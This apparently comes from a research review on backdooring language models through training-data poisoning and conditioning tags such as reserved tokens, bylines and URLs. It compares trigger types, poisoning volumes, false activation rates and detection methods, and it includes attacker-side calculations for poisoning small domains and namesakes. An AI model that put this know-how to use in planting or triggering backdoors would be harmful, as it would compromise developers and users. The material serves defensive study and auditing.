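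The harm token seems to reduce how often models fulfill harmful requests after further fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training, and then measured how many harmful requests it fulfilled. A model pretrained on raw data fulfilled 38.8%, and one pretrained on rewritten, refusal and moral-education texts fulfilled 20.0%. Adding the harm token in pretraining reduced the rate to about 8%. A model with ordinary pretraining, in which the token was introduced during instruction tuning, fulfilled about 30%.

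The main experiments don't test whether entering the token produces harmful text. In theory it should. Write h for the harm token and x for a passage near it. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | h) / p(x) = p(h | x) / p(h)

The search uses the token as a warning, so the token must be much more likely near harmful passages than on average. In an ideal model, the token's presence makes a harmful passage more likely by the same factor. Suppose the model gives the token a probability of 20% near a harmful passage and 0.5% on average. An ideal model would then be 40 times as likely to write that passage near the token as it is on average.

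A model can be better at predicting the harm token from harmful text than at producing harmful text after the token, or the reverse. Training covers both directions, because the token appears at random positions, before some harmful text and after other harmful text. Mo and colleagues' dataset tokens controlled refusals almost perfectly, which shows that a model can respond strongly to a reserved token in its input. However, the refusal and moral-education texts may make the harm token less effective at producing harm. The developers also included tagged examples in 10% of the safety data for instruction tuning, so that the model would keep interpreting the token correctly. Those examples could strengthen the link between the token and harm or teach the model to refuse when it sees the token, depending on what the tagged answers contain.

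Researchers could easily settle the question by turning off the search, running a set of neutral and harmful prompts with and without the harm token in front, and comparing the outputs. Until someone does this, it would be prudent to treat a harm token as a likely trigger for harmful text and to keep users from entering it.

### Under-trained tokens

Some vocabulary entries hardly ever occur in a model's training data. Developers often build the tokenizer from a different, smaller collection of text, so a string that is common there may be almost absent from the main data. They also add spare special tokens for later fine-tuning. Models tend to behave strangely when given such tokens, for instance by failing to repeat them.

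Land and Bartolo use a model's embeddings to detect under-trained tokens, because tokens that never occur in training end up with similar embeddings. In the open model OLMo, where they could count every token in the training data, the embeddings closely tracked the counts. They then asked each model to repeat the suspicious tokens, and confirmed a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability above 1%. This test typically confirmed 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Tang and colleagues report much higher rates in recent models, such as 11.9% for Qwen3.8-27B, but they also include tokens that a model can't spell or whose letters it can't count.

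An under-trained token is attractive as a trigger because it has few ordinary uses that could interfere with the payload. The best evidence comes from fingerprinting, in which developers train a model to give a secret response to a secret input so that they can prove ownership later. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a straightforward use of a backdoor, and *MEraser* (2025) lists rare, under-trained and ordinary tokens among the triggers developers have used.

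Cai, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *UTF*, compared under-trained tokens with random ones. They fine-tuned four models of about 7 billion parameters each to answer a sequence of 11 to 15 tokens with a fixed sequence of five tokens. They measured the false activation rate by entering 500 random sequences of similar length.

| Model | Under-trained tokens: response learned? | False activation rate | Random tokens: response learned? | False activation rate |
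|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Yes | 5.6% | Yes | 92.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | Yes | 2.8% | No | – |
| AmberChat | Yes | 0% | Yes | 40.0% |
| Gemma-7B | Yes | 0% | No | – |

With under-trained tokens, all four models learned the response and rarely gave it to the wrong input. With random tokens, two models failed to learn it, and the other two often gave it to unrelated sequences. The fingerprint in the Llama model survived later fine-tuning on each of four other datasets, probably because the tokens rarely appeared in those datasets.

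This result only partly carries over to a poisoned conditioning tag. Cai and colleagues trained each model on one pair for 30 passes, which is far more concentrated exposure than a few hundred documents in a web crawl would give. The response also consisted of under-trained tokens in one condition and random tokens in the other, so the trigger may not explain the whole difference. But the low false activation rates fit the idea that a token with its own little-used embedding makes a precise trigger.

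Many under-trained tokens are ordinary strings, such as fragments of usernames or computer code, which anyone can type. They offer an attacker the advantages of both kinds of tag, because they have their own barely trained embeddings, like reserved tokens, and can appear on any web page, like bylines. An attacker might even be able to create one, since Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in the StarCoder2 tokenizer to a single document in the data used to build it.

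## Bylines and URLs as triggers

A reserved token gets its meaning from the documents that a developer's pipeline attaches it to. A byline or a web address is ordinary text, which changes an attacker's position in four ways:

- The model already has associations with the words. A domain with "hospital" in it suggests medical text even if the corpus contains no page from that site.
- Parts of the tag recur elsewhere. Many authors are called Maria and many sites have "journal" in their address, so training on one tag also changes how the model responds to others.
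- Genuine documents may carry the same tag and dilute the malicious ones.
- Anyone can type it, in a prompt or on a web page that a model later reads. A developer can stop users from entering a reserved token, but blocking people's names would break many ordinary requests.

### Readable and unreadable tags

A tag can be useful in training even if its name is unreadable. Gao and colleagues replaced each web address in their corpus with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0". A model trained on these hashed URLs averaged 56.7 on their ten benchmarks, the same as with readable domain names and a point above standard training. A random string can only help through the documents it accompanies, so they conclude that tags speed up training mainly by grouping related documents. An attacker's invented byline could therefore work as a trigger even if it meant nothing beforehand.

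The benchmark prompts contained no tags, so this experiment doesn't show how well a hashed string steers the output. Readable names almost certainly matter more for tags the model has never seen. An invented address such as factquizmaster.com can help only because the model has learned something about "fact" and "quiz" from other text. A model trained on hashes has no basis for interpreting an address that wasn't in its training data.

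Hashing domain names would limit the spread of a payload from one domain to similar ones but would not protect the poisoned domain itself. If a product hashes the domain a user types, the hash of the attacker's domain selects the attacker's pages just as the readable name would.

The level of detail in a tag also matters. When Gao and colleagues used only the ending of the domain, such as "org", the average score fell by about half a point. Full page addresses scored 56.8, no real improvement on domain names. An ending is a poor trigger because so many genuine documents share it. A full address is nearly unique to its page, so a model learns little from the whole string and has to rely on the parts that recur, such as the domain or a folder name.

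### How many documents share a domain

A small fraction of domains supplied most of the documents in the web corpus that Gao and colleagues used for their main experiments. They report the first row of this table and the combined share of the first two rows. The other figures are calculated by subtraction.

| Domains, by size | Documents per domain | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 0.2% | More than about 1,000 | 41.6% |
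| Next 1.8% | About 100 to 1,000 | 23.5% |
| Remaining 98% | Up to about 100 | 34.9% |

These figures also give a range for the average size of a small domain. Let N be the number of domains. The middle group contains 0.018N domains with 100 to 1,000 documents each, or between 1.8N and 18N documents in total. That is 23.5% of the corpus, so the whole corpus has between 7.7N and 77N documents. The small domains hold 34.9% of these:

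average documents per small domain = 0.349 × (7.7N to 77N) / 0.98N ≈ 3 to 27

The earlier pretraining experiments created a simple backdoor with 250 poisoned documents. If an attacker could publish that many under a domain with 27 genuine documents, 90% of the domain's documents would be poisoned. The share would be 99% with three genuine documents and 71% with 100. For about a third of the corpus, then, the genuine documents under a tag offer little protection.

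The largest domains are much safer. English Wikipedia supplied 0.256% of the documents, more than any other domain. In a corpus of 100 million documents, that would be 256,000, and an attacker would need 2.3 million malicious documents to make up 90% of those with the Wikipedia tag. This protection can fail on subjects the domain rarely covers, as it can with a prolific author. Stack Overflow and Reddit are also among the 50 largest domains, but their users write the pages, so outsiders can add documents under those tags without breaking into the sites.

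Publishing under somebody else's small domain is harder, because an attacker has to break into the site or buy the address after its owner lets it lapse. If the attacker buys the address and the corpus combines crawls from different years, the old and new owners' pages will carry the same tag. An attacker can use somebody else's byline without doing either. Gao and colleagues counted domains, not authors, but the number of documents per byline is probably uneven too, because most people publish little.

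Few people will ever type a small domain, which is a drawback for attackers unless they plan to enter the tag themselves. An attack that relies on ordinary users needs a tag that people trust and use, and most of those have many genuine documents. A specialist source can be an exception. A rare-disease charity's website might have only 30 pages and still be the first source that patients think of.

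One possible precaution is to remove rare tags. Gao and colleagues kept only the most common domain names and replaced the rest with "unknown". This lost some of the training benefit, but the models still scored higher than with standard training. A cutoff of 100 documents would not stop the attack described here, because the attacker's 250 documents would put the domain above it. A cutoff of 1,000 would replace the attacker's domain with "unknown", unless the attacker published enough documents to pass that cutoff too.

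### Poisoned suggestions for one developer's files

The closest precedent for a poisoned byline comes from code completion. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) poisoned models to suggest insecure code when a programmer had to make a security decision, such as which encryption mode to use. The targeted version of the attack was meant to do this only in files from a particular project, company or developer.

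The researchers identified each target by text that appeared near the top of its files but rarely in other projects' files. This could be a copyright notice, a "Written by" line with a developer's name and email address, the name of an imported module, or a standard opening comment. In one project, a single author line appeared in 92% of the files. In another, two module names covered 77%. The researchers also searched 1,000 random files from other projects, and each target's identifying text almost always appeared in fewer than 1% of them.

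These features came from the first 15% of each file, because the models received only the code before the cursor. They were in much the same position as a conditioning tag, although nobody had added them to steer a model.

Schuster and colleagues tested model poisoning, in which the attacker fine-tunes a finished model, and data poisoning, in which the attacker only adds files to the training corpus and the developer trains the model as usual. The poisoned examples made the insecure choice when they had the target's features and a secure choice when they didn't. The table shows how often the insecure choice was the top suggestion of a model based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with over 100 million parameters.

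| Insecure suggestion | Model poisoning: target's files | Model poisoning: other files | Data poisoning: target's files | Data poisoning: other files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption mode | 73.6% | 0.3% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| Outdated security protocol | 69.6% | 0.8% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| Weak password-based encryption | 71.5% | 0.1% | 37.7% | 25.4% |

The rates for the target's files are attack success rates, and those for other files are false activation rates. None was above 4% before the attacks. Model poisoning produced a much more precise trigger than data poisoning, which is closer to what someone who publishes under a forged byline can do. With data poisoning, the insecure choice was only about 1.5 to 2.3 times as common in the target's files as in others, and a tester would have found it in roughly a quarter of unrelated files.

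Results varied even more for a second system, Pythia, a code-completion model unrelated to the language models of the same name. After data poisoning, it suggested the outdated protocol in 96.7% of the target's files and 11.7% of others, but it never made the weak encryption mode its top suggestion. Pythia also discarded comments before processing the code, so a name in a comment could not have acted as a trigger. Removing bylines before training would give the same protection, but they could then no longer serve as conditioning tags.

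A poisoned byline might be a more precise trigger in a conditioned model than the GPT-2 results suggest, because GPT-2 wasn't specially trained, as a conditioned model is, to treat the top of a file as a guide to the rest. But the researchers repeated the identifying text several times in each file they poisoned for GPT-2, while a byline usually appears once. They also placed the text within a few lines of the insecure choice, whereas in the test files it could be much further away, which may have lowered the success rate.

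Tests that don't include the target's features could miss these attacks. Data poisoning did not reduce the models' general accuracy. Model poisoning made GPT-2 safer outside the target's files, where the outdated protocol fell from 3.0% of top suggestions to 0.8%, probably because of the secure examples.

Schuster and colleagues also tried two methods that search for poisoned files by their effect on a model's internal state. These methods wrongly flagged between 18% and 90% of clean files, even though the researchers gave them some of the attacker's files as examples. Another method, which removes inactive parts of the network and then retrains it on clean code, largely removed the backdoors from GPT-2 but reduced its accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points.

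They expected a more direct search to work for a known target. The defender would extract the text that identifies the target's files and look for it elsewhere in the training corpus. An author could ask for this search on their own byline, but a developer could not easily run it for every author.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, extended their earlier name-triggered attack on news summaries to translation and text generation. The payloads included toxic language and support for a chosen claim. They report that the attacks raised performance on the attacker's objective by 20% to 30%, while standard measures of quality stayed high. The slant could also pass to models that other people trained on poisoned data or built from a poisoned model. The trigger was a name mentioned in the input, not the name of its author. The results therefore show that a model can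 link a behaviour to an ordinary name, but not whether it would distinguish an article by Maria Lindqvist from an article about her.

### How far a trigger spreads to similar text

If a backdoor's trigger is ordinary text, similar text may also activate it. Lelle (2026) measured this directly in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. The study is a single-author preprint on small classifiers, so it shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how common it is in large language models.

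Lelle trained adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to separate harmless prompts from prompt injections, which insert unwanted instructions into a model's input. The clean training set had 546 examples. The poisoned examples were injections with a short citation in front and the label "benign". The citation began with "per" and referred to a section of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that set out internet standards.

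With 25 poisoned examples, every injection in the test set passed as harmless when the citation came first. Accuracy on unaltered prompts was still about 96%. Lelle then tried other openings. The results below are for an adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples.

| Text before the injection | Injections labelled harmless |
|---|---|
| The citation used in training | 100% |
| The same citation with different capitals, spacing or punctuation | 100% |
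| Other RFC citations with a section number | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 90% |
| Citations of ISO, OWASP and similar authorities, with a section number | 17% |
| The same authorities without a section number | 18% |
| A section number alone | 5% |
| Rare, unrelated phrases | 3% |

The adapter had linked the payload to the letters "RFC" rather than to technical citations in general. Meaning may still have had some effect, because the other authorities were more effective triggers than unrelated phrases. Jia and Wu's reward annotations also kept their effect when a related word replaced the original, so a trigger's effect may spread to phrases with related meanings as well as to phrases that share its text.

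As the backdoor became stronger, similar citations also triggered it more often. With 20 poisoned examples, the original citation triggered it 53% of the time and other RFC citations with section numbers 26%. With 25 examples, the rates were 100% and 92%. If this pattern held for conditioning tags, an attacker who published more documents under one tag would also gain more control over similar tags.

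#### A different model, a different part of the trigger

Another model trained on the same poisoned data learned to respond to a different part of the citation. Lelle trained three adapters for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with 25 poisoned examples each. Two learned the backdoor well and the third learned it only partly. In the two successful adapters, openings that began with the letters "per" triggered the backdoor 84% to 90% of the time on average, compared with 6% to 10% for all other openings.

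RFC citations that were nearly perfect triggers for Qwen were weak for Llama unless they began with "per". Even a nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory" worked at least 85% of the time, because Llama's tokenizer starts that word with the same token. The original citation in capitals worked no more than 8% of the time.

Lelle could not explain why the models picked different words. One possible cause is that the two models differ in whether they learn more readily from rare tokens, such as "RFC", or common ones, such as "per". Whatever the cause, an attacker who chooses the training text does not fully control which part of it becomes the trigger, and a defender who knows the poisoned text cannot be sure which part did.

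The broad spread probably also depends on gaps in the training data. If few or no clean examples began with an RFC citation or the word "per", an adapter could respond to either in every context without increasing its loss. Correctly labelled clean examples containing the same words would have penalised this.

#### A trigger made of common words

A second trigger spread much less to other openings. Lelle trained Qwen adapters with a longer phrase of mostly common words that claimed an administrator's permission. With 25 poisoned examples, the three adapters let through 67%, 82% and 90% of injections. Close variants of the phrase averaged 58% to 70%, and every unrelated group of openings stayed at or below 3%.

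In the one adapter for which Lelle describes the variants separately, changing the verb or the last word hardly mattered, but putting the phrase in capitals cut the success rate from 82% to 42%. The adapter seems to have learned a combination of several words, probably because the phrase contained no single rare word that could serve as the trigger by itself.

#### What the spread means for detection

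Lelle used the spread to build a detector that does not need the exact trigger. It puts a set of test phrases in front of known injections and records how often each phrase makes the adapter call them harmless. It then computes the average of these rates and the gap between the highest rate and the average. A narrow trigger produces a large gap, while one that spreads widely also raises the average.

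The detector separated all 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones, even when the test phrases left out the original trigger, as long as they included other RFC citations. When the test phrases had no RFC citations, the two statistics caught 83% and 87% of the poisoned adapters, with no false alarms. The missed adapters had all been trained with 15 to 19 poisoned examples, and their backdoors were unreliable.

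The second trigger was much harder to find. When none of the test phrases resembled it, the gap for a clean adapter was as large as the gaps for two of the three poisoned adapters. The average clearly flagged two of the three poisoned adapters, and the third was borderline. A developer who tests a conditioned model with a list of well-known bylines would face the same problem, because the test can only find a poisoned byline if the list includes it or something similar enough to activate it.

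The other detector examines the weights without running the model. Poisoning changed the size of the weight updates, and one measure of this change separated every poisoned adapter from every clean one for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the same measure ranked a poisoned adapter above a clean one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, because differences between random starting points hid the effect of the poison. This method would be difficult to apply to a conditioned model trained from scratch, because it compares adapters trained for the same task, and few developers have several clean versions of a large pretrained model.

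### Namesakes, subdomains and invented addresses

None of these experiments used a byline or domain name as a conditioning tag, so applying their results to namesakes and similar web addresses is an inference.

Two people with the same name share one byline, and the model can distinguish them only by the rest of the text. Suppose a baking writer named Maria Lindqvist has 10,000 articles, and a cardiologist of the same name has 60 on heart disease. If an attacker publishes 250 malicious articles on heart disease under that name, 250 of the 310 articles on the subject, or 81%, are malicious. The baking articles don't dilute that share because they cover a different subject. An attacker who happens to have the same name as a trusted author wouldn't need to forge anything.

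Whether a payload spreads to people who share only part of a name depends largely on which part the model learns. A rare surname could work like "RFC" and trigger the payload for relatives and strangers who have it. A name made of two common words is more like the second trigger, so the model might respond only to the full name. The word "By" is an unlikely trigger, despite what happened with "per", because it begins a huge number of genuine bylines. A payload should spread less easily to an author with many documents of their own, since the model learns from those documents what to expect under that name.

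Subdomains raise a similar issue because Gao and colleagues used the whole host name as the tag, so math.stackexchange.com had a different tag from other Stack Exchange sites. Some hosting services give each customer a subdomain, which lets an attacker create a tag that has no genuine documents but shares most of its text with a well-known one. The well-known domain's own pages should keep the payload from spreading to it, but other customers' subdomains, with only a few pages each, would have less protection.

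Invented addresses may be the most vulnerable to poisoning because no training documents carry them. When someone makes up an address for a medical site, the model's output depends on what it learned from addresses with similar words. An attacker wouldn't need to guess the exact address, because a poisoned site that shares some of its words might be enough, especially if those words are rare elsewhere in the corpus.

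Later clean training could reduce this spread, as it did for strings that resembled the trigger in Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment. By the end of training, the backdoor would then affect fewer people with similar names.

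## Experiments comparing rare strings with ordinary text

A rare string should make a precise trigger, because clean training text hardly ever contains it. Ordinary text has the advantage that victims may enter it themselves. Four studies provide evidence on which advantage matters more, but their results conflict, partly because some changed other things along with the string. None used a reserved token or put the trigger at the start of a document as a conditioning tag.

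### File paths against a rare string

The largest difference comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which tested agents that turn user requests into terminal commands. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. About 500,000 short poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the tokens. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so a fixed payload gives lasting control over what happens on the victim's machine.

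The rare trigger was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks that doesn't appear in ordinary text. An attacker would have to plant it somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger was any file path that included the company name "anthropic". People who work on that company's machines would type such paths anyway, so the attacker wouldn't need to plant anything after the model's release.

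All later training used clean data. The models went through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and finally reinforcement learning on terminal tasks with checkable answers.

The researchers then sampled 32 answers to each of about 1,000 test prompts per trigger. Pass@32 is the fraction of prompts for which at least one of the 32 answers contained the payload. This metric suits cases where an attacker gets many attempts and needs only one to succeed. Pass@1 is the fraction of all answers that contained the payload, which is the success rate for a single attempt.

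| Model size | File path: Pass@32 | File path: Pass@1 | Rare string: Pass@32 | Rare string: Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the runs varied widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Pass@32 with the file path ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the difference between the triggers is still clear, since the worst run with the file path reached 87.9% and the best run with the rare string reached 20.0%.

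Pass@32 makes the two triggers look closer than they are. At the largest size, the path did about 9 times as well as the rare string by that measure, but 28 times as well on a single attempt. Comparing the two measures also shows how unevenly the successes fell. If every answer had the same independent chance p of containing the payload, then

Pass@32 = 1 − (1 − p)³²

If p were 1.8% on every prompt, Pass@32 would be 44%, but the rare string reached only 10.5%. Its successes were therefore concentrated on about a tenth of the prompts, where roughly 17% of answers contained the payload. A tester who knew the rare string and tried it once on each of 20 prompts would have about a 70% chance of never seeing the payload.

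Clean post-training made the backdoor more visible. With the file path, the largest model's Pass@32 averaged 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of training. The researchers attribute the low initial figure to the model not yet having learned the chat format used in the tests. A developer who tests only the pretrained model could miss a payload that appears once the model has been trained as an assistant.

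#### New paths and false activations

None of the file paths in the main tests had appeared in the poisoned documents. Paths that had appeared there worked about as well, with a Pass@32 of 92.2% after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 92.0% for new paths. The model had learned the general pattern rather than a list of paths. If tags behave the same way, a model that learned a payload from many full web addresses on one domain would probably also produce it for addresses on that domain that the attacker never used.

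False activations were very rare. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced the payload on a standard set of 300 terminal tasks. When the researchers removed the rare string from the test prompts or replaced it with a harmless identifier, at most 0.06% of answers contained the payload. Models trained without poison never produced it. Poisoned and clean models had almost the same benchmark scores, so the scores did not reveal the poisoning.

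The controls for the file path were weaker. They did not include similar requests with another company's name in the path, so they can't show how closely a path must match the trigger to activate the backdoor. This test would matter most for a byline or web address.

#### Smaller numbers of documents

The researchers also tried far fewer poisoned documents. The table gives Pass@32 after all post-training, and a dash means they report no such run.

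| Model size and trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, rare string | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 billion, file path | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 1.7 billion, rare string | 0.0% | – | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion, file path | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 4 billion, rare string | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion, file path | 0.0% | – | – |

Each cell reports a single run, and the smaller models also saw less text in total. Chance clearly played a large part. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did much better with 50,000 documents than it did on average with about 500,000 in the main experiment, and the largest model did slightly better with 2,500 than with 50,000. The largest model's 1.4% means that 14 in 1,000 prompts produced the payload with the trigger, while none did without it.

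The file path's advantage appeared with about 500,000 documents, and there is no evidence of it at 2,500 or fewer. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish. That number was not enough in these runs, where the payload was an exact command that had to survive post-training and appear in an unfamiliar format. An attacker who wants more than gibberish from a poisoned tag may need many more than 250 documents.

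### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

All these figures come from documents that stated the link between trigger and payload in ordinary prose, in styles such as a changelog or a forum answer. In a second design, the poisoned documents were invented conversations with the trigger in a request and the payload in the reply. The researchers wrote these in 32 public chat formats, none of which the finished agent used.

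Demonstrations did much worse than stated rules. At 4 billion parameters, Pass@32 after post-training for the file path was 3.2% with demonstrations and 92.7% with stated rules. For the rare string, it was 0.0% and 10.5%. The researchers suggest that a stated rule teaches the model something it treats as a fact and can apply in new formats, whereas a demonstration teaches a habit that later chat training easily overwrites. They did not test this explanation directly.

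A model learns a malicious conditioning tag from demonstrations. Each poisoned document shows the tag followed by malicious text, and none has to explain what the tag does. The low figures for demonstrations may therefore be the better guide to what happens when somebody types a poisoned byline into a chat. They are a poorer guide to a conditioned model that writes documents in its training format, because the tag then appears in the same place as in training.

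An attacker might also poison a tag through stated rules, by publishing pages that describe what a certain author recommends or what a certain site contains, without putting the author's byline or the site's address at the top. Adding genuine articles under the byline to reduce its malicious share might then give less protection, because the false description would be in documents that don't carry the tag. Nobody appears to have tried this with a conditioned model. The attack should be harder with a reserved token, since the model would have to connect a written description to a token that doesn't appear in the text.

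### Why this is not a clean test of the string

The file path experiment shows that ordinary text can be a very effective trigger. It does not show that ordinary text is better than a rare string, because the two sets of test prompts differed in other ways.

The path was part of the user's request, whereas the rare string usually sat in a separate block after the request, such as a pasted log or chat message, and had nothing to do with the task. To check whether this placement mattered, the researchers also inserted the string at a random point in the request. Pass@32 for the largest model was then 12.5%, close to the original 10.5%. Placement in a separate block therefore explains little of the gap, though the string's irrelevance to the task could still explain much of it.

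The tasks also differed. Prompts with a file path asked the agent to set something up, which could plausibly involve downloading and running a script. Prompts with the rare string asked for jobs such as finding files or reading logs, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing. Because the payload fitted the setup requests much better, a model that had learned both triggers equally well might still have produced it more often after a path.

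The path trigger also took many forms that shared one word, while the rare string never changed. This variety may have helped the model learn a more general link between the trigger and the behavior.

A fairer experiment would test each trigger in both kinds of request. If the path still did far better than the other trigger on requests to find files or read logs, the kind of string would be a more convincing explanation. If both triggers did well on setup requests, the fit between payload and request would probably matter more.

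A byline at the top of a document differs from both triggers. A conditioned model has learned to use the text in that position, even though a byline usually isn't the subject of a request. This should make a byline more effective than a stray string in an unrelated block, though no experiment has measured by how much.

### The same requests with either trigger

The difference nearly disappeared when researchers kept the position and type of request the same. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) poisoned the preference-tuning data, which requires access to a later stage of training than publishing web pages does. They added a trigger to violent requests and marked the harmful answer as the preferred one. The poisoned examples amounted to 1% or 10% of the clean data. The trigger was "SUDO" in one condition and a single angry sentence, chosen at random, in another.

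The experiments covered six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters at both poisoning rates. "SUDO" had the higher attack success rate in nine of the twelve comparisons, by at most 7.6 percentage points, and the angry sentence was ahead by up to 2.5 points in the other three. A natural sentence can therefore work about as well as a rare string when the input contains the exact sentence used in training.

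Dutta and colleagues were more interested in whether a backdoor would respond to angry sentences that weren't in the training data. They compared random sentences with representative ones, each from the middle of a cluster of similar sentences. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model at the 1% poisoning rate.

| Trigger in the poisoned data | Success with a trigger from training | Success with new angry sentences |
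|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 71.0% | 47.8% |
| One random sentence | 67.3% | 49.1% |
| One representative sentence | 68.9% | 60.7% |
| 100 random sentences | 66.6% | 62.4% |
| 100 representative sentences | 69.3% | 71.7% |

The poisoned examples for "SUDO" contained no angry sentences from this collection, so 47.8% is a rough baseline for how often such a model answers violent requests harmfully without its own trigger. Measured against this baseline, the effect of training on one random sentence hardly spread to other sentences, much as Lelle's trigger of common words seldom spread to unrelated phrases. The effect spread further with one representative sentence, and after training on a hundred of them, new sentences triggered the behavior as well as those used in training. By analogy, a payload tied to a single byline might be triggered only by that byline, but an attacker who poisoned many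 similar bylines could teach the model to respond to the whole group.

These backdoors were imprecise. The 8-billion-parameter models in the table gave harmful answers to about 24% of the prompts meant to test normal behaviour, whichever trigger the researchers used. Only a quarter of those prompts were violent requests without a trigger, so the false activation rate on those requests could have been much higher.

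Natural text's clearest advantage was its normal appearance. Adding "SUDO" to a prompt raised its perplexity by 59%, while adding the representative sentences raised it by 2.7%. A filter that detects improbable text would be more likely to flag a rare string than a plausible byline.

### The cost of a common word

Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* that a common word made a much worse trigger than a rare string. They edited a finished model's weights directly, rather than poisoning training data, so that a trigger would shift the model's internal state towards complying with harmful requests. To protect normal behaviour, they restricted the change to directions that ordinary prompts barely use.

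They tried four triggers on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using a standard set of harmful requests. The unmodified model almost always refused these.

| Trigger | Attack success rate | False activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 53.5% | 2.3% |
| "ek" | 53.0% | 2.8% |
| "here" | 65.9% | 61.3% |
| A phrase of three unusual words | 28.8% | 1.0% |

The model edited to use "here" as a trigger complied almost as often without the word as with it, so the backdoor barely depended on it. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the word's close connection with ordinary contexts, which prevented the edit from separating triggered prompts from others.

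A common word would also be a poor trigger in poisoned training data, but the likely symptom would be a low success rate instead of widespread false activations. A corpus contains "here" in millions of harmless documents, so training would push the model to ignore the word or combine it with other clues. The exception is a common word that rarely appears in the same position in the clean data, as was probably the case with "per" in Lelle's adapters.

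The three-word phrase activated the backdoor precisely, but the model often began to comply and then gave no usable harmful answer. This weakness may also come from the editing method, because the three-word triggers planted in Gaperon's pretraining data worked well.

### Combining several ordinary words

Several ordinary words together can be a much more precise trigger than one. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters to leak stored personal information when a query contained every word in a chosen set. The words came from specialist subjects such as livestreaming and dementia care, and could appear anywhere in the query. For each set, the researchers used 2,500 poisoned examples, mixed with comparable queries that lacked the words.

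| Words in the trigger | Attack success rate | False activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% |

The ranges cover the three models and, for attack success, three subjects. Longer triggers improved both rates, but the three-word phrase in the weight-editing study was weak. Trigger length alone is unlikely to explain this disagreement because the two studies differ in many ways. For example, Zhang and Pei gave their models thousands of examples to learn the combination from, whereas Yin and colleagues calculated a single change to the weights.

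Small false activation rates matter when the trigger is rare. If one query in 10,000 contains the trigger, a false activation rate of 1.2% would make the payload appear about 120 times without the trigger for every time it appeared with it. At 0.1%, the ratio would still be about ten to one. Users would report the fault long before the attacker benefited much. An attacker who poisons a seldom-used byline would therefore need a more precise trigger than one who poisons a name that people often enter.

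The measured rates may also be too favourable to the attacker. Zhang and Pei looked for false activations in 5,000 general queries, few of which would have concerned the specialist subjects. They did not test queries that contained only some of a trigger's words. With a byline as the trigger, such partial matches would often occur, because many people share a first name or a surname, and others write about the same subjects.

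### Four kinds of tag compared

The table combines these results with the earlier evidence on conditioning tags. "Measured" means an experiment tested that kind of string in some setting, but never as a poisoned conditioning tag. "Inferred" means the answer follows from related experiments or from how tags work, and "unknown" means the evidence doesn't support even a rough estimate. An obscure byline or URL has few or no genuine documents in the training data, and a famous one has many.

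| | Reserved token | Rare string | Obscure byline or URL | Famous byline or URL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Documents needed** | Unknown: no pretraining experiment has poisoned one | Measured: 250 for gibberish, but 2,500 gave only 1.4% Pass@32 for a command | Inferred: similar to a rare string, plus enough to outnumber any genuine documents | Inferred: enough to outnumber the genuine documents on the chosen subject |
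| **False activations** | Inferred: few, because ordinary text should not produce the token | Measured: at most 0.06% of answers in the command-line agents | Inferred: few if the whole name or address acts as the trigger | Unknown: text about the author or site might also activate it |
| **Who can enter it** | Inferred: the developer, or anyone if the tokenizer converts typed text | Inferred: anyone, but in practice only someone who knows it | Inferred: anyone, including users who invent a similar address | Inferred: anyone, and ordinary users will do so without prompting |
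| **Spread to similar strings** | Inferred: little, because the token has its own embedding | Measured: some at first in a language-switching test, then little after more clean training | Inferred: wide if the model learns one rare word, narrow if it learns a combination | Inferred: complete for namesakes, and limited for authors with many documents of their own |
| **Ease of audit** | Inferred: easiest, because the developer can list and test every reserved token | Measured: "SUDO" raised perplexity by 59%, so a filter may notice it | Inferred: hardest, because there are too many names and addresses to test | Inferred: moderate, because a tester can list famous names but must also choose the right subject |

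## Finding and preventing malicious tags

Searching an ordinary model for a backdoor means considering every possible string at every position in a prompt. Conditioning tags narrow the search because they appear in a known place and follow a format the developer chose. Reserved tokens narrow it further because the tokenizer lists them all. A developer can test every one of 100 reserved tokens, but may have millions of tags to test if the model is conditioned on web addresses.

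### A tag audit

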